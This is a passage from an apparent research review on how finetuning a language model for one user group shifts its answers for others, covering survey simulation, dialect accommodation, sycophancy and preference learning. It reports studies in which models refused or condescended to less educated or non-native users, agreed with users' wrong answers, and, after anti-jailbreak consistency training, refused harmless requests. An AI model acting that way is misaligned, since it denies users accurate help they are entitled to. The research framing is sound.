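| Bielik, Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |
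| Qwen, Chinese targets | 5 | +0.082 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen, other Chinese | 18 | +0.085 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen, Slovaks | 23 | −0.001 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen, Americans | 17 | −0.047 | 15 | 1 |

Bielik's distance rose by an average of 50.2% for the Chinese profiles and fell by 10.4% for the Slovak ones. In the overall average, the Slovak decreases offset about two fifths of the Chinese increases. The five worst-served profiles were all American before finetuning and all older Chinese people afterwards. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance rose to 0.439, about three and a half times its original value.

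Whether this made Bielik less fair depends on the comparison. The Chinese profiles had started with the lowest average distance, which rose to about 0.25, still slightly below the American average of about 0.28. The differences between countries therefore shrank. But the worst-served profile was now further from its real respondents than any profile had been before, and the average distance over all 63 profiles also rose slightly.

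### What the finetuning may have taught

Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned to give higher answers and did so for every profile. Higher answers suited Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, but not Chinese respondents. The prompts stated each person's country, so the model could in principle have confined the change to Americans. But the training data included only Americans, so it lacked the contrasting examples that Clarke and colleagues used to tie a behaviour to one user.

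The Qwen results raise doubts about how much either model learned about culture. Qwen was finetuned on answers from a mostly secular population, yet its answers about God rose even higher for the targets it moved further from. Its answers also moved closer to those of the American respondents. A general rise in the answers would explain both changes and Bielik's results. Bielik may have matched its targets better partly because higher answers happened to be right for them. Finetuning another copy of Bielik on answers from other profiles would help to test this.

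The researchers suggest that Qwen did worse because it is smaller and because its earlier preference training discouraged answers that dismiss religion. Qwen also started much further from its targets than Bielik, so two models aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The paper also reports that Bielik's losses grew with a profile's cultural distance from the targets, with a correlation of 0.57. But it measures distance using country averages, and there are only three countries, so the correlation mostly restates the differences in the table.

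These results come from one question in one wording, three countries and two finetuned models, and the respondents were simulated. They show that finetuning for one group can change what a model assumes about another, even when the prompt says who the person is. A model that overestimates how religious an elderly Chinese man is would be a poor substitute for him in a survey, but the study doesn't show that it would give him worse advice.

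Czolgowski and Iyasele propose penalizing the model during training when it moves away from the real answers of other groups. The penalty would resemble the one Zhao and colleagues used to protect the default persona, but nobody has yet tried it on these profiles.

### German and Mexican finetuning

Finetuning a model for one country doesn't always improve it, even for that country. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) finetuned six open models separately for Germany and Mexico. The German dataset had 2,100 question-answer pairs and the Mexican one had 1,050, all in English and based on 50 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested the models on four other questions, about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, with simulated respondents from five countries.

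Their score combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1, and higher is better:

$$\text{PFS} = \left(S_{\text{acc}} \cdot S_{\text{adapt}} \cdot S_{\text{struct}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Accuracy, $S_{\text{acc}}$, is one minus the average Wasserstein distance between the model and each group. Adaptability, $S_{\text{adapt}}$, compares how much the groups differ in the model's answers with how much they differ in the survey. It falls if the model makes the groups too similar or too different. Structure, $S_{\text{struct}}$, is a rank correlation that measures whether the same pairs of groups are similar in the model's answers and in the survey, with negative values counted as zero. The formula multiplies the three quantities, so the score is zero if any of them is zero.

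To illustrate why all three are needed, the researchers invented a population made up of three groups. One model gives every group the population's overall mix of answers, and another swaps the answers of two groups. Both reproduce the whole population perfectly and have an accuracy of about 0.93, but both score zero, because the first erases the differences between groups and the second assigns them to the wrong groups.

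On average, German finetuning lowered the score by 0.024 and Mexican finetuning lowered it by 0.014. The breakdown by country is more informative:

- After German finetuning, the score fell by 0.021 for Germany and 0.019 for the other countries.
- After Mexican finetuning, it fell by 0.010 for Mexico and 0.035 for the other countries.

Neither country gained on average, and Mexican finetuning did more harm outside Mexico than inside it. These averages are small, and the individual results were very mixed. German finetuning raised the overall score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Two of the six models improved on average under both kinds of finetuning, and another got worse by more than 0.1 under both.

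Mexican finetuning moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also made their answers for different kinds of Mexicans more alike. Median adaptability within Mexico fell from 0.616 to 0.421. Comparing only the averages would have made the finetuning look successful. German finetuning also reduced adaptability within Germany, and when the models wrote out their answers, it moved their average away from the German one.

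Tuning for a group can therefore help some of its members and make answers worse for others. "Mexicans" includes students and pensioners, and the clinic's "nurses" includes new graduates and specialists. An answer that suits the typical member may be wrong for many of the others.

### Training on many countries at once

A developer could try to avoid favouring one country by training on data from several. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, finetuned six models on answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. Each model's answers then matched real people's answers better on average.

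But the finetuned models gave nearly the same answers whoever they were simulating. The researchers measured how much answers differed between countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before finetuning and below 11 afterwards. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't prevent this.

The human figure is probably too high a target. Two people with the same country, age and education often disagree, so a model that gives its best guess for each profile will vary less than they do. But one version of Gemma-2 fell to 0.5, which is so low that its answers could barely differ between countries.

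On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the finetuned models gave "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a retreat to a cautious middle option, but always answering "trust somewhat" would have been closer to the respondents' answers on average.

Although the average improved, the match with real answers got worse for some people. For one Nigerian profile, it got worse in every model family, falling from 51.5 to 37.6 out of 100 in the Qwen models. This profile was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. But Nigeria was one of the 14 countries in the training data, so including a group's answers doesn't guarantee that the group will benefit.

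### When other groups gain

Finetuning can help people outside the target group if they have the same needs as the group. The clinic's finetuning on correct doses could help patients as well as nurses, even if the missing warnings harmed patients.

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports gains beyond the training task. The researchers had GPT-5 mini simulate people from ten East and Southeast Asian regions who wanted practical help, such as a Malaysian father arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel. Another copy of the model played the assistant and received notes on local taboos and on what a good answer should include. The researchers used 27,860 conversations that a judge model had given full marks to finetune two 8-billion-parameter models.

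Both models improved slightly on tests they hadn't trained for. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge, values and safety rose by 0.88 percentage points for Llama and 0.52 for SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia. The average score for recognising abusive language rose by 2.49 points for Llama and 0.80 for SEA-LION. However, two of the ten abuse datasets accounted for about three quarters of Llama's gain. On one of them, a set of Malay comments, Llama improved by 11.1 points while SEA-LION got worse by 2.8.

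The dataset was more than 20 times as large as Bielik's and much broader, covering 58 ethnic, religious and regional identities and seven areas of life, from food to housing. Either difference could explain why the average results were better. The tests came from the same part of the world as the training data, so they show that the training helped with other tasks, but not whether it helped or harmed users elsewhere. Tan and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

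A very small dataset from one country can also improve a model's accuracy on questions about others. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) used 12 examples from a single Arab country and tested models on everyday customs in 13. Their two main methods were putting the examples in the prompt and DITTO, which starts with SFT and then trains the model to prefer the human examples to its own attempts. With DITTO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 17.6 percentage points from 51.7%.

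Much of that gain probably had little to do with Arab culture. Examples about life in Indonesia or the United States raised Qwen's accuracy on the same questions to 67–70%, about as high as the Arab examples did. When the test scored the probability of full answers instead of a choice between lettered options, DITTO with Arab examples improved Qwen by only 0.3 points. The 12 examples may mainly have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, which helps with questions about any country.

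Adding the same examples to the prompt lowered the multiple-choice accuracy of ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, by an average of 14.9 points. ALLaM had started at 69.9%, so it had less to learn about the format and its accuracy had more room to fall.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A model's habit can also spread from one group of users to another in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case to Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality that few people used. Its system prompt asked the model to be a playful and wise mentor. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

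The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a reward signal in reinforcement learning, not a small SFT dataset. OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage the Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

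OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The habit can still be much rarer without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might double from 0.02% to 0.04% of other answers. That increase would be easy to miss in a test of ordinary conversations, but it would affect people who never asked for a nerdy assistant.

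SFT probably helped pass on the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI reuses some of the answers its models produce during reinforcement learning as SFT examples, and it found many mentions of these creatures in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the reused answers, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from them. Still, examples written for one group of users can end up in the training data of a later model for everyone, and the text may not show where they came from.

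OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data to exclude examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Filtering alone may not remove such a habit, since removing examples had little effect in Google DeepMind's experiments.

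## Matching each user or answering everyone alike

The clinic could stop its model from giving patients answers meant for nurses in two ways. It could give everyone the same full answer, or it could have the model adapt to whoever is asking. "Adapting" covers several different things, though, and some of them make answers worse:

- Accommodation shifts the way of writing towards that of the user, such as using British spelling with someone who writes "colour". It changes only style.
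- Personalization changes the content to suit something the user has said or clearly shown. Someone who mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, needs a different answer about aspirin.
- Stereotyping changes the content to suit a guess about the user that rests on a group they seem to belong to. An example is a cruder explanation of mortgages for someone who writes in a dialect.
- Sycophancy agrees with or praises the user at the expense of accuracy.

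A model can stereotype users without accommodating their way of speaking. For example, it might answer a dialect speaker in Standard English but leave out half the explanation. Personalization and sycophancy are easier to confuse because both respond to something the user said. The difference is whether what the user said changes the right answer. Taking warfarin changes which painkillers are safe, but believing that aspirin is harmless doesn't. Models can still learn to go along with such beliefs, partly because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with their own views.

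### One question from four users

Suppose four people ask a chatbot whether nuclear power is safe. One says she is eight years old, and another says he designs reactors. A third writes "Nuclear power safe or not ah?" in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The fourth mentions that she has always voted Green.

A good answer to any of them would say that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, that serious accidents are rare but can force whole towns to move, and that some of the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. These differences seem justified:

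| User | Wording | Detail | Facts and stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Simpler | Explains radiation, leaves out accident statistics | Same |
| Reactor designer | Technical | Skips the basics, adds accident statistics | Same |
| Singlish speaker | Up to the user | Same as for a speaker of Standard English | Same |
| Green voter | Same | More on waste, if that is her worry | Same |

The child's answer can leave things out, but it must not say that accidents never happen. The chatbot can't check that the man designs reactors. If he doesn't, he only misses an explanation that he can ask for. A false claim to be a nurse could do more harm, so a model should need better evidence before it drops a drug warning.

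The Singlish speaker may find a reply in Singlish friendly or mocking, which is a reason to let him choose how the chatbot replies. His Singlish is also evidence that he lives in Singapore. The chatbot could use that openly by adding a sentence that starts "If you're in Singapore", without making the whole answer depend on it. But his Singlish is no reason to give him a shorter or simpler explanation.

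If the Green voter asked whether her country should build more reactors, her values would matter, and the chatbot could explain how the choice looks to someone who cares a lot about nuclear waste. A conservative who cares as much about waste should get the same explanation.

On this view, a difference between answers is justified if it helps with what the user asked, is based on something they said or showed, and doesn't change the facts. One way to check is to imagine all four users reading each other's answers. The child and the engineer would probably still prefer their own. The Singlish speaker could fairly complain if everyone else's answer was more thorough, as could the Green voter if the chatbot had exaggerated the dangers only for her.

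### Uniform or adapted answers

The main argument for uniform answers is that models can guess wrong about who the user is. Suppose 10% of the visitors to the clinic's website are nurses and the rest are patients. If the model recognises 90% of the nurses from how they write but also mistakes 10% of the patients for nurses, then out of 1,000 visitors it gives the short answer to 90 nurses and 90 patients. Uniform answers are also easier to check, since a developer can read one answer instead of one for every kind of user.

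However, a uniform answer still favours particular readers. Giving everyone the pharmacists' "1 g PO QDS" would treat all users alike but suit only the nurses. Answering everyone in Standard English likewise suits people who grew up with it, and everyone else has to adapt.

Whether to match each user depends largely on which mistakes do more harm. A nurse who gets an unnecessary warning loses a few seconds, while a patient who doesn't get the warning could take too much paracetamol. The clinic could therefore give everyone the full answer by default and shorten it for users who ask. This wouldn't work for the child, who can't use the full answer and may not know what to ask for instead.

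### Who gets worse answers

Some users get worse answers even though nobody decided to treat them differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of invented and real people. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The differences were smaller on science exam questions.

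Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. It refused some users' questions on topics including nuclear power and women's health, but answered the same questions for others. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

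These models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. People also rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating an identity with sounding like a member of the group. In two open models, saying "I'm Black" led to more refusals, while an instruction in African American English led to fewer. Results from stated biographies may therefore not apply to users whose writing is the only clue to who they are.

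Newer models still do worse with some kinds of writing. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. Every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. To test whether this happens because models split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens, Yang made nine smaller models read the text character by character. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, which suggests that it comes mostly from what the models have learned.

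A user's fluency in English can also affect the answers. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens had a model translate writing requests that people had typed in Chinese into English of varying proficiency. Five aspects of the English, including organization, vocabulary and spelling, varied on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. The answers rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they mirrored poor organization and limited vocabulary.

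The overall quality of the answers also fell. Answers scored between 0.04 and 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each extra point of fluency in one aspect of the prompt, and about 0.21 points higher when the model was ten times larger. Some of the loss could come from missing information, because prompts that score low for content are vaguer. But among requests with similar meanings, better vocabulary and spelling were still associated with better answers.

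Matching a user's writing style can hurt the user. Someone who asks for help with a job application wants a letter that suits the employer, and a letter as badly organized as the request won't. Writing in their own language may not help users either. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested models on questions unrelated to any particular culture, and none did better in any of 13 local languages than in English.

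### Gaps that grow during finetuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked for the training stage at which such differences appear. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues and another guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and all spoke English. The models read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

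Base models with 7 billion parameters did this only 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. After finetuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the change came from supervised finetuning, and later preference-based training had much less effect. In one version of Mistral, supervised finetuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English.

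All three groups of speakers gained, so a developer who only checked for losses would have found nothing wrong. But the base models could hardly play the game, which left little room for a gap to show, so SFT may have revealed a difference that pretraining had already created. Yang's results fit this explanation, because in base models, two dialect versions of the same problem would change the weights in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in Standard American English.

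Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Finetuning moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

Results for other languages were better, apparently by accident. Tülu's developers meant to train it on English, but 13.1% of its roughly 1.3 million SFT examples were in other languages. Its question answering improved in most of the nine languages tested but got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples.

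### Measuring how closely a model matches its user

Kou, Li and colleagues studied accommodation directly in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026). They wrote 287 requests and used rules to produce versions in six varieties of English: British, Australian, African American, Appalachian, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. They paired each version with one in Standard American English that had the same content. In one African American English request, the user has a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" and asks whether "y'all" have any tips.

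The researchers gave the requests to ten open model lineages. A lineage is a series of versions of one model, saved after successive stages of training. To measure how far the replies moved towards the user's variety, they calculated a convergence ratio:

$$\mathrm{CR}_v = \frac{\overline{D}_v(\text{replies to } v) - \overline{D}_v(\text{replies to twins})}{\overline{D}_v(\text{requests in } v) - \overline{D}_v(\text{twins})}$$

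Here $v$ is the variety and $\overline{D}_v$ is the average density of its features in a set of texts. Density is normally the proportion of possible places for a feature where it actually occurs. For spelling, it is the number of features per 100 words, because a reply may offer few such places. The ratio is 0 if the replies to the two versions don't differ and 1 if they differ as much as the requests do. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

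For example, suppose the British requests contain 5 more British spellings per 100 words than their American twins, and the replies to the British requests contain 0.6 more per 100 words than the replies to the twins. The ratio is then 0.6 / 5, or 0.12.

In the open model OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. Matching of informal writing fell much further, from 0.413 in the base model, when it used the same chat template as the later versions, to 0.039 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO. The finished model still answered formal requests more formally, however.

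The base model hardly matched African American English in the constructed requests. Its ratio was at most 0.022, and the ratio after SFT was close to zero. On 225 real tweets in African American English, the base model's ratio was higher, at up to 0.150, and the ratio after DPO was only 0.009. The constructed requests may therefore understate what finetuning removed.

The finished model could still write in African American English. When the researchers asked it to, it used the measured features at 0.567 times their rate in real text, compared with 0.009 times by default.

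Finetuning doesn't have to make every reply standard English. Five deployed chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had ratios between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, but none exceeded 0.009 for African American English.

### What uniform replies can hide

Two models could answer everyone in Standard English and still have learned different things about their users. If one reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, a tester who reads a hundred replies will probably see neither. Kou and colleagues therefore looked at how each training stage changed the probabilities of particular replies.

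They took a standard reply, $y_0$, and made a version that differed only in having features of the user's variety, $y_v$. For any request $x$ and reply $y$, the effect of a training stage is the change in log-probability per token:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p_{\text{after}}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The matching bonus compares these changes for a request in the variety, $x_v$, and its standard twin, $x_0$:

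$$\mathrm{MB}_v = \big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_0)\big] - \big[\hat r(x_0,y_v)-\hat r(x_0,y_0)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much training shifted the model towards the matched reply, relative to the standard one, for a user of the dialect. The second measures the same shift for a user of Standard English. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general shift for or against the dialect.

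As a made-up example, suppose training lowers the model's preference for a reply in African American English over one in Standard English by 0.05 when the user writes African American English, and by 0.03 when the user writes Standard English. The bonus is the difference between these two changes, −0.02. Training has made the model less likely to use the dialect with both groups, and the drop is larger for users who write in it.

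In OLMo-2-7B, DPO produced a bonus of 0.002 for British spelling, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.018 for African American English. After adjusting for the length of the replies and how likely they were before DPO, the bonus was higher for British and Australian spelling than for African American English and Singlish in all ten lineages, by an average of 0.020 per token. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that difference would change the relative odds by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

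SFT had the same kind of effect. In OLMo-2-7B, its bonus was 0.011 for British spelling, −0.015 for African American English and −0.021 for Singlish. The unadjusted difference between the two British and Australian varieties and the two stigmatized ones was 0.032, more than twice the DPO difference. After adjustment, SFT favoured the same varieties in all four lineages where the researchers measured it. Example answers can therefore teach a model to treat users' varieties differently even if its replies look equally standard.

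The evidence for this is weaker than ten out of ten suggests. Kou and colleagues chose the adjusted comparison after registering their plans, and the analysis they had registered gave a clearly positive result in only two lineages. Without the adjustment, OLMo-2-32B showed the opposite pattern. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and slang, so the difference may come from the type of feature rather than its prestige. However, British spelling and Singlish particles such as "lah" both involve vocabulary and spelling, and their bonuses had opposite signs in seven lineages.

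### Training a model to match without caricature

Kou and colleagues also tried to make a model accommodate its users. Their calibrated accommodation pairs are preference data for DPO, with three kinds of comparison:

- for a dialect user, a reply with about as many dialect features as the request is better than a standard reply;
- for the same user, that reply is also better than one with dialect features in every sentence;
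- for a user of Standard English, a standard reply is better than one full of dialect.

These pairs made up a third of the DPO data for OLMo-2-1B. To see whether the model had learned more than a list of phrases, the researchers tested it on dialect features that the pairs didn't contain. The convergence ratio for those features rose by 0.173 compared with a control model, and the model used almost no extra dialect with users of Standard English.

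Training only on pairs that preferred dialect to standard replies raised the ratio by a similar 0.201, but the model exaggerated the dialect. Its replies to Singlish speakers had 10.41 times as many of the trained features as the requests did, and some dialect also appeared in replies to users of Standard English. Supervised finetuning on the well-matched replies before ordinary DPO didn't increase matching.

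Training on the calibrated pairs met only two of the five targets the researchers had set in advance. Replies to users writing in African American English had only 0.17 times the user's density of dialect features. When users explicitly asked for Standard English, the model still added 0.68 more dialect features per 100 words than the control did. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the ratio of reply density to user density rose by just 0.017.

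Ignoring a request for Standard English is the most serious of these failures because it takes the choice away from the user. Kou and colleagues cite a study in which Black Americans preferred mainstream American English from a chatbot in formal settings and were more open to African American English in informal ones. A model that always matched the user's English would still sometimes answer in a variety they didn't want, since the way someone writes a question doesn't determine how they want it answered.

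### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

A developer may instead want certain facts about the user not to affect the model's answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record the model's answer to a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. They then add a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and finetune the model to give its original answer to the new prompt. This is ordinary SFT on the model's own answers, so the examples don't bring in another writer's habits.

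When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 4B avoided choosing it 74.0% of the time after this training, up from 62.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions slipped from 90.3% to 89.1%. Finetuning Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead cut its accuracy on ordinary questions to 66.4%. Training the model's internal activations to stay the same with and without the user's suggestion reduced sycophancy about as well.

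The training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues used the same method to make Gemini refuse harmful requests disguised by role-play and similar tricks. On one test, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers also warn that a model might learn to ignore details that matter.

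Whether a cue about the user is irrelevant depends on the question and on which part of the answer it would affect. Voting Green has no bearing on how many people nuclear power has killed, but it matters if the user asks which party's energy policy would suit her. Being eight doesn't change the death toll either, but it should change the wording. Consistency training on whole answers can't separate facts from wording, so if "I'm eight" were the cue, the model would learn to give a child the same answer as an adult.

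Dialect and fluency are better candidates for answering everyone alike, at least in content. A developer could treat a request in Standard English as the clean prompt and its Singlish version as the wrapped one, then finetune the model to give both users the same answer. This might reduce the differences in quality found by Yang and by Zhou and colleagues, although neither study tried it. The finetuning would also teach the model to answer Singlish speakers in Standard English, whether or not they wanted that.

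The method also depends on good answers to the clean prompts, and a prompt without cues isn't necessarily neutral. If the clinic removed every sign of who was asking, its model might well answer as if to a nurse. Consistency training would then teach the model to leave out the warning about cold remedies even when a patient's daughter had said who she was. The clinic would first have to correct the model's answers to prompts without cues.

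## What preference-based training learns when users disagree

The clinic could show nurses and patients pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model on their choices instead of correcting its answers by hand. Nurses would probably choose the answer that gives only the dose, while patients would probably choose the one that warns about cold remedies. If nothing in the prompt reveals who is asking, one model can't always give both groups the answer they want. SFT and preference-based training handle this conflict differently.

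### What each method aims at

Suppose a share $w_g$ of the example answers comes from group $g$, whose members answer prompt $x$ with $y$ with probability $p_g(y\mid x)$. If all answers are equally long, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mixture

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,p_g(y\mid x)$$

The average SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators gave it. This is because the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the demonstrators' mixture of answers and the model's probabilities. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero only when they match.

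For preference-based training, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the standard formulas. Developers fit the reward $r$ with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

They then look for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty:

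$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so $r - \beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

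$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

DPO is trained towards the same probabilities, so any problem with combining different people's preferences remains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the reward model with an implicit one, "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

### A worked example

Suppose the clinic has three possible answers to a question about paracetamol. Answer $a$ is the bare dose, $b$ is a full explanation with every warning, and $c$ is the dose with one line about cold remedies. Nurses make up 60% of the users and rank $a$ over $c$ over $b$. Patients make up the other 40% and rank $b$ over $c$ over $a$.

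If the clinic runs SFT on each group's favourite answer, the model gives $a$ 60% of the time and $b$ 40% of the time. It never gives the compromise, $c$, because $c$ is nobody's favourite.

If the clinic collects comparisons instead, $a$ beats $c$, $a$ beats $b$, and $c$ beats $b$, each by 60 to 40. A single reward can't match all three results, because if $a$ scores above $c$ and $c$ above $b$, the gap between $a$ and $b$ must be larger than either of the other two. The best fit gives rewards of about 0.27 for $a$, 0 for $c$ and −0.27 for $b$. It predicts that $a$ beats $c$ 57% of the time and $b$ 63%.

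The table shows how often the trained model would give each answer if the reference model gave all three equally often.

| Training | Bare dose ($a$) | Compromise ($c$) | Full explanation ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on each group's favourite | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Preferences, $\beta = 1$ | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| Preferences, $\beta = 0.1$ | 93% | 6% | under 1% |

With a weak KL penalty, a 60% majority gets its favourite answer 93% of the time, and patients, who are in the minority, nearly always get the answer they like least. With a strong penalty, patients get their least favourite answer less often than they do after SFT. Whether preference-based training is worse for a minority than SFT therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

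The result also depends on the reference model. If the clinic starts from the SFT model, $c$ has a reference probability of zero, so the trained model would never give $c$, however high its reward. It would give $a$ 72% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.7% with $\beta = 0.1$.

Most of the conflict disappears when the prompt reveals the group. If a system prompt identifies the user as a nurse or a patient, SFT can teach the model to give nurses $a$ and patients $b$. Preference-based training can learn a different reward for each kind of prompt. Since all the nurses in the example agree, the gap between the rewards for $a$ and $b$ on nurse prompts would grow without limit. In practice, developers prevent this by stopping the fitting early or penalising large rewards. Either way, nurses would nearly always get $a$ and patients $b$.

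The clinic's actual SFT data came only from nurses' questions, which corresponds to a model that gives everyone $a$. Collecting patients' preferences afterwards may not fully repair this. Suppose that after SFT the model gives $b$ with probability 1 in 1,000. For $b$ to become as likely as $a$, its reward must be about $6.9\beta$ higher than $a$'s. If $\beta = 0.1$, this only requires two thirds of patients to prefer $b$ to $a$, but if $\beta = 1$, 999 in 1,000 would have to prefer it, even if the prompt shows that the user is a patient.

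### Pooled comparisons as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. It can be the rater's identity, as in the clinic, or the instructions the rater followed.

They proved that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning against the others. In the clinic's example, the Borda count is 60% for $a$, 50% for $c$ and 40% for $b$, the same order as the rewards. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward can take any value for each answer. A real reward model has to generalise across prompts, so it will follow the rule only approximately.

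A Borda count depends on which other answers are compared, and this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the patients realise that $b$ can't win and claim to prefer $c$ to $b$. Everyone now ranks $c$ above $b$, so the Borda count of $c$ rises to 70%, while that of $a$ stays at 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, the model would give $c$ about 95% of the time, so the patients would usually get their second choice instead of their last.

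The same comparisons could come from patients who really do like $c$ best. The model would then favour $c$ although 60% of users prefer $a$ to both alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to follow a majority among the known weaknesses of Bradley-Terry training. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that weighting the comparisons differently can make the reward follow pairwise majorities. That would stop the patients' tactic from working, but the model would also always follow the nurses' preferences.

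### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with an invented chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time but could keep a poorer student from going to college.

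The comparisons show which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered. The clinic has the same problem. Imagine that people could score answers from 0 to 10, and that everyone gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to their least favourite. If everyone gives the compromise 9, it has by far the best average:

| Score for the compromise | Average for $a$ | Average for $c$ | Average for $b$ |
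|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

If everyone gives that answer a 1, it has the worst average value. Users rank the answers the same way in both cases, so their comparisons are also the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm that learns from such comparisons alone can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data.

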